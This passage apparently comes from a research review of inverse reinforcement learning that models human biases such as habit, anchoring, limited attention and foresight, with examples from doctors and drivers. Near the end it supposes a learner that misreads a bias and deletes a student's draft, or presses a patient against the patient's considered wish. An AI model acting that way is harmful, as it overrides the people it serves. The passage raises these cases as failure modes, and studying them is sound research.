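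The tests used 8,000 demonstrations on 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. The researchers scored each inferred reward by the share of the available reward a machine could obtain by acting on it. Averaged over 12 kinds of simulated person, the learner scored 89.5% when it was given the rewards in 7,000 of the tasks and 86.4% when it instead assumed the person was near-optimal. The same network scored 79.7% when trained to assume noisy-rational behaviour and 67.0% when trained to assume perfect choices. When the learner assumed nothing about how well the person chose, it scored 2.6%, which fits Mindermann and Armstrong's argument that some such assumption is necessary.

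The network was also a poor planner, and in many cases the harm from this outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The next table compares the network with an exact planner that assumes the person makes no mistakes.

| Simulated person | Exact planner, assumes no mistakes | Learned planner, some rewards known |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98.1% | 86.9% |
| Naive about temptation | 96.1% | 91.1% |
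| Overconfident | 97.5% | 82.1% |
| Naive, with random error | 47.7% | 98.5% |
| Overconfident, with random error | 8.7% | 79.2% |

Systematic error alone hardly hurt the exact planner, even though its model of the person was wrong. It did worse mostly because of random error. An exact planner that allowed for random error might have beaten both, but the comparison does not include one.

The two studies measured different things, which is why these results seem to contradict the finding that ignoring a bias is worse than learning nothing. Chan, Critch and Dragan measured how much probability the learner gave to the exact reward. In the grids of Shah and colleagues, a machine could earn nearly all the available reward by finding the best square and staying there, and most of the biased people eventually reached that square. A hospital's case is closer to the study by Chan, Critch and Dragan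 if its machine has to weigh one harm against another in new patients, because knowing the best outcome doesn't show how to make those trade-offs.

Experts may also violate the assumption that they plan the same way in every task. Shah and colleagues point out that people have rules of thumb for particular kinds of task. A doctor who overestimates the benefits of defibrillators may judge antibiotics accurately, and a bias learned from decisions about one would then distort the reward inferred from decisions about the other.

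### Errors that a person repeats

The noisy-rational model assumes that each mistake is independent of earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the observer knows the reward, the model favors route B as strongly on the fifth day as on the first.

Their alternative puts probabilities on whole policies instead of single actions:

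P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here J(π) is the total reward a person can expect from following policy π. Good policies are more likely than bad ones, but a person with a bad policy keeps following it. Each observed action changes the probabilities of the policies, and therefore the predictions.

As a simplified example, suppose everyone has a usual route and takes it nine days out of ten. Before seeing anything, the observer thinks there is a 27% chance that this person's usual route is A. The observer therefore gives the person a 32% chance of taking route A on the first day, 72% after one day on route A, and 90% after four such days.

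Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In all three kitchens, the noisy-rational model predicted players' next actions no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as a program trained to copy people in the same kitchens, and the only human data it needed were the earlier moves in the same game, which lasted less than three minutes. A machine trained to cooperate with the new model's predicted players also did better than one trained with the noisy-rational model, but its partner in the test was a program that imitated people rather than a person.

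The researchers knew the reward in all these tests. They argue that if a model can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the reward from behaviour. This is a sound objection to the noisy-rational model, but it doesn't show that the new model would recover the reward, and they left reward inference to later work.

The new model might make a learner less confident when an expert repeats the same choice. Suppose that an expert chooses B in ten similar cases, and the learner knows that one option is better by 1 but not whether it is A or B. With a β of 1, the noisy-rational model treats each choice as separate evidence that favours B by 2.7 to 1, so ten choices favour it by about 22,000 to 1. Suppose instead that the expert follows a fixed policy of always choosing A or always choosing B, and is 2.7 times as likely to follow the better policy. The ten choices then count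 as one, and the evidence for B remains 2.7 to 1. If A is better, the learner still favours B, but much less confidently, and other evidence could change its estimate. The new model would not help with a regional custom unless it also allowed for doctors adopting their policies from one another.

### Optimistic and inattentive doctors

Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, combine limited attention with biased beliefs. The first part of their model has the same form as the rational-inattention formula, except that the benefit of each choice depends on what the expert believes about the patient. The second part describes how those beliefs go wrong:

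b(m) ∝ b₀(m) exp(K(m)/τ)

Here m is a possible account of how the world works, such as how accurate a test is, and b₀(m) is the probability of m that the evidence supports. K(m) measures how well things would turn out if m were true. The expert believes what it would be pleasant to believe when τ is small and positive, and follows the evidence when τ is very large. A third part represents reluctance to change beliefs.

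A simulation shows why it can matter which part is at fault. A doctor orders tests that are 70% accurate and then diagnoses a patient as ill or healthy. Half of the patients are ill, so the probability of illness is 84% after two positive tests and 93% after three. A wrong diagnosis is 3.6 times as bad as a correct one is good. An unbiased doctor waits for the third test, but two kinds of biased doctor stop after the second. One overestimates the strength of the test evidence, while the other judges it correctly but needs less of it before stopping.

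Standard IRL infers nearly the same reward for both doctors. The inferred ratio is 2.7 for the first and 2.6 for the second, as if both were less worried about mistakes than they are. Jarrett and colleagues' model distinguished the two biases, but the researchers had given it the true reward, so it had to infer only the biases.

They did the same with real records of 1,737 patients from a study of Alzheimer's disease, in which clinicians decided every six months whether to order a brain scan. The researchers set the reward themselves. Each scan subtracted 1, and reaching 90% certainty about the patient's condition added 2.5. They then inferred how optimistic the clinicians seemed, using a measure (1/τ) on which 0 is neutral. It was 0.26 across all patients, but below 0.002 for women, for patients over 75 and for carriers of a gene that raises the risk of the disease.

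Jarrett and colleagues note that these groups match known risk factors. They say the numbers describe how clinicians appear to behave, without claiming that clinicians think this way. That caution is necessary because the method assumes the same reward for every group. If clinicians or families care more about certainty when a patient is over 75, that will show up in the results as a difference in beliefs.

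### Newer tests

Most of the older evidence comes from simulated people with biases programmed by researchers. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, used a more realistic setting but still simulated the people, in this case drivers who notice only some of the objects around them. The learner is given the drivers' goals and has to infer what they tend to overlook.

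In a small driving game, some drivers ignored patches of ice, where a car slips sideways 40% of the time. Standard IRL failed to reproduce this behaviour, even when the researchers let it fit the amount of noise, the discount rate and an extra reward for driving on ice. The real driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, whereas the fitted driver crossed mainly the first and sometimes never reached the goal.

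This is more hopeful than the case of a simple push, which a learner can absorb into the reward unnoticed. In a task with many steps, a designer can see from a poor fit that something is missing. But the poor fit appeared here because the reward could change only in a few ways. With a neural network that can reward any action in any situation, the error would have been easier to miss.

The learner recovered the tendency to ignore ice or traffic cones fairly well, but had trouble with parked cars. The game penalized hitting a parked car so heavily that drivers paid attention to them regardless of their bias. Similarly, a doctor's bias might be hard to measure when the danger is obvious. The method also recovered biases in ten scenes from real traffic, using 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver. Banerjee and colleagues leave testing on human drivers, and inferring the reward and the bias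 together, to later work.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, did infer both from real people. In one task, 52 people crossed a busy road in a simulator. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a simulated highway. The model assumes that each person has a single reward but looks further ahead in some situations than in others:

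P(a | s) = Σ w_h(s) P_h(a | s)

P_h is the behaviour of someone who adds up rewards over the next h steps and uses a rough estimate for rewards after that. The weight w_h(s) is the probability that the person looks h steps ahead in situation s. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched what people did in episodes not used to fit the model.

| Model | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
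|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Same foresight everywhere | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Foresight varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Foresight varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Modelling limited foresight clearly improved the predictions, and letting it vary with the situation improved them further, but the inferred rewards hardly changed. Their correlation with the rewards from standard IRL was about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, close to the correlations of roughly 0.80 to 0.87 between two runs of the same method. So a learner can predict people's behaviour much better while inferring nearly the same preferences.

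The study also does not show which reward was closer to what the participants wanted, because it did not measure that independently. Kim and colleagues did compare the inferred foresight with questionnaire answers. People whose foresight varied less between situations reported more anxiety, but the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' task scores.

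The noisy-rational model therefore predicts real people's actions worse than models that allow for habits or limited foresight, at least in games and simulators, which supports the older criticism of it. The evidence that these alternative models also recover people's values more accurately still comes mainly from simulations. Researchers could test this claim by giving people a known reward to pursue, as Ghosal and colleagues did with seven participants, and checking which model recovers that reward.

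### Matching the model to the error

The errors documented in doctors and judges call for different models, and each model needs a measurement that the choices do not provide.

A model can include a recorded anchor, such as a triage note that names heart failure, as a covariate, like the cz term fitted earlier. This requires outcomes or randomly assigned notes to estimate how much real information the anchor carries. But a term that shifts judgments by a fixed amount does not accurately describe a doctor who gives later evidence too little weight.

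Suppose an anchored doctor starts from a clot risk of 2% and gives new findings half their proper weight. A strong finding that multiplies the odds by 10 should raise the risk to 17%, but the doctor's estimate rises only to 6%. A weak finding that doubles the odds should raise the risk from 2% to 3.9%, but the doctor's estimate rises only to 2.8%. The error in log-odds is 1.15 in the first case and 0.35 in the second, so a model that shifts every estimate by the same amount cannot describe both. Asking doctors to write down a probability before and after each finding would show whether their error is constant or grows with the strength of the finding.

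The model can represent habit as a prior over actions, the p0 in the rational-inattention formula. The designer can measure it in cases where the options are equally good, since nothing else should then favour either one. Suppose a nurse chooses the default 80% of the time in such cases, which gives log-odds of 1.4. In another type of case, the nurse chooses it 60% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.4. Subtracting the habit leaves −1, so the nurse considers the default worse in these cases, despite usually choosing it. For this to work, someone must establish that the options are equally good in the first set of cases, and the habit must be equally strong in both. Jarrett and colleagues included habit in their formula but gave every action the same starting probability in their tests, so the tests provide no evidence on how well this works.

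A regional custom may reflect a belief that doctors in the area share. The model then needs a separate belief for each region and a single reward for all regions. Suppose a procedure does 1 unit of harm to every patient and brings a benefit of V to those it helps. Doctors who think it helps 30% of patients will perform it if V is above 3.3. If it actually helps 10%, a learner that assumes the doctors know this will infer from their choice that V is above 10.

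To correct the inference, researchers would have to ask doctors both whether they would recommend the procedure and how often they expect it to succeed. They could then show some of the doctors clinical trial results. Doctors who stop recommending the procedure were acting on a mistaken belief. Those who accept the lower success rate but still recommend it may value the benefit more, be following colleagues, or be worried about lawsuits.

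Differences in skill call for a model like the one Chan, Gentzkow and Yu fitted to radiologists, in which skill is the quality of the signal each expert sees. This model is more developed than the other three because they fitted it to thousands of real experts. A hospital without near-random assignment and later diagnoses could have all its radiologists read the same few hundred scans with known outcomes. To allow for overconfidence, the hospital should also ask the radiologists how accurate they think they are. The test scans should resemble their ordinary work, including in how rare the disease is.

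One expert may make all four errors. A learner that estimates them all from choices alone can raise its estimate of any one error and lower its estimate of another without changing its predictions. The safest approach is to measure each error separately, then infer the reward with the measured values held fixed or nearly fixed.

### When the model explains away a real value

A structured model can do more harm than the noisy-rational model if it represents the wrong error. Shah and colleagues return to the student who underestimates how long a paper will take and misses the deadline. A learner that attributes the missed deadline to a bias toward short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine designed to help the student could then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

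People disagree about such explanations too. Evans and colleagues asked 31 people why someone had walked past one donut store and eaten at another further away. Some thought the person didn't know the first store was open, some that the person preferred the second, and some that the person had been heading for a cafe and gave in to temptation. A machine should point out the nearer store in the first case, leave the person alone in the second, and suggest a route that avoids donuts in the third. Their learning algorithm assigns a probability to each of the three explanations, which is safer than choosing one in advance, but it can consider only the explanations its designer has included.

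A learner that models bias can also make the opposite mistake to inventing a value, by dismissing a real one. Suppose a patient refuses a treatment that causes 4 units of suffering now and brings a benefit two months later. Taken at face value, the refusal means the patient values the benefit at less than 4. A learner with a model of short-sightedness can instead infer that the benefit is worth 10 to the patient, who discounts it to 10/3, or about 3.3, because it is two months away. If the learner corrects for this supposed error, it will press the patient to accept. But if the patient values the benefit at 3, the learner is overriding a considered wish that a learner using the noisy-rational model would have respected.

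Both explanations fit the refusal, but they predict different choices about a treatment that would start in six months. With the same discounting, the short-sighted patient would agree to it now, since the suffering counts for 4/7, or 0.57, and the benefit for 10/9, or 1.11. The patient who values the benefit at 3 would still refuse. Hospital records seldom include this kind of choice, so someone would have to ask the patient about it.
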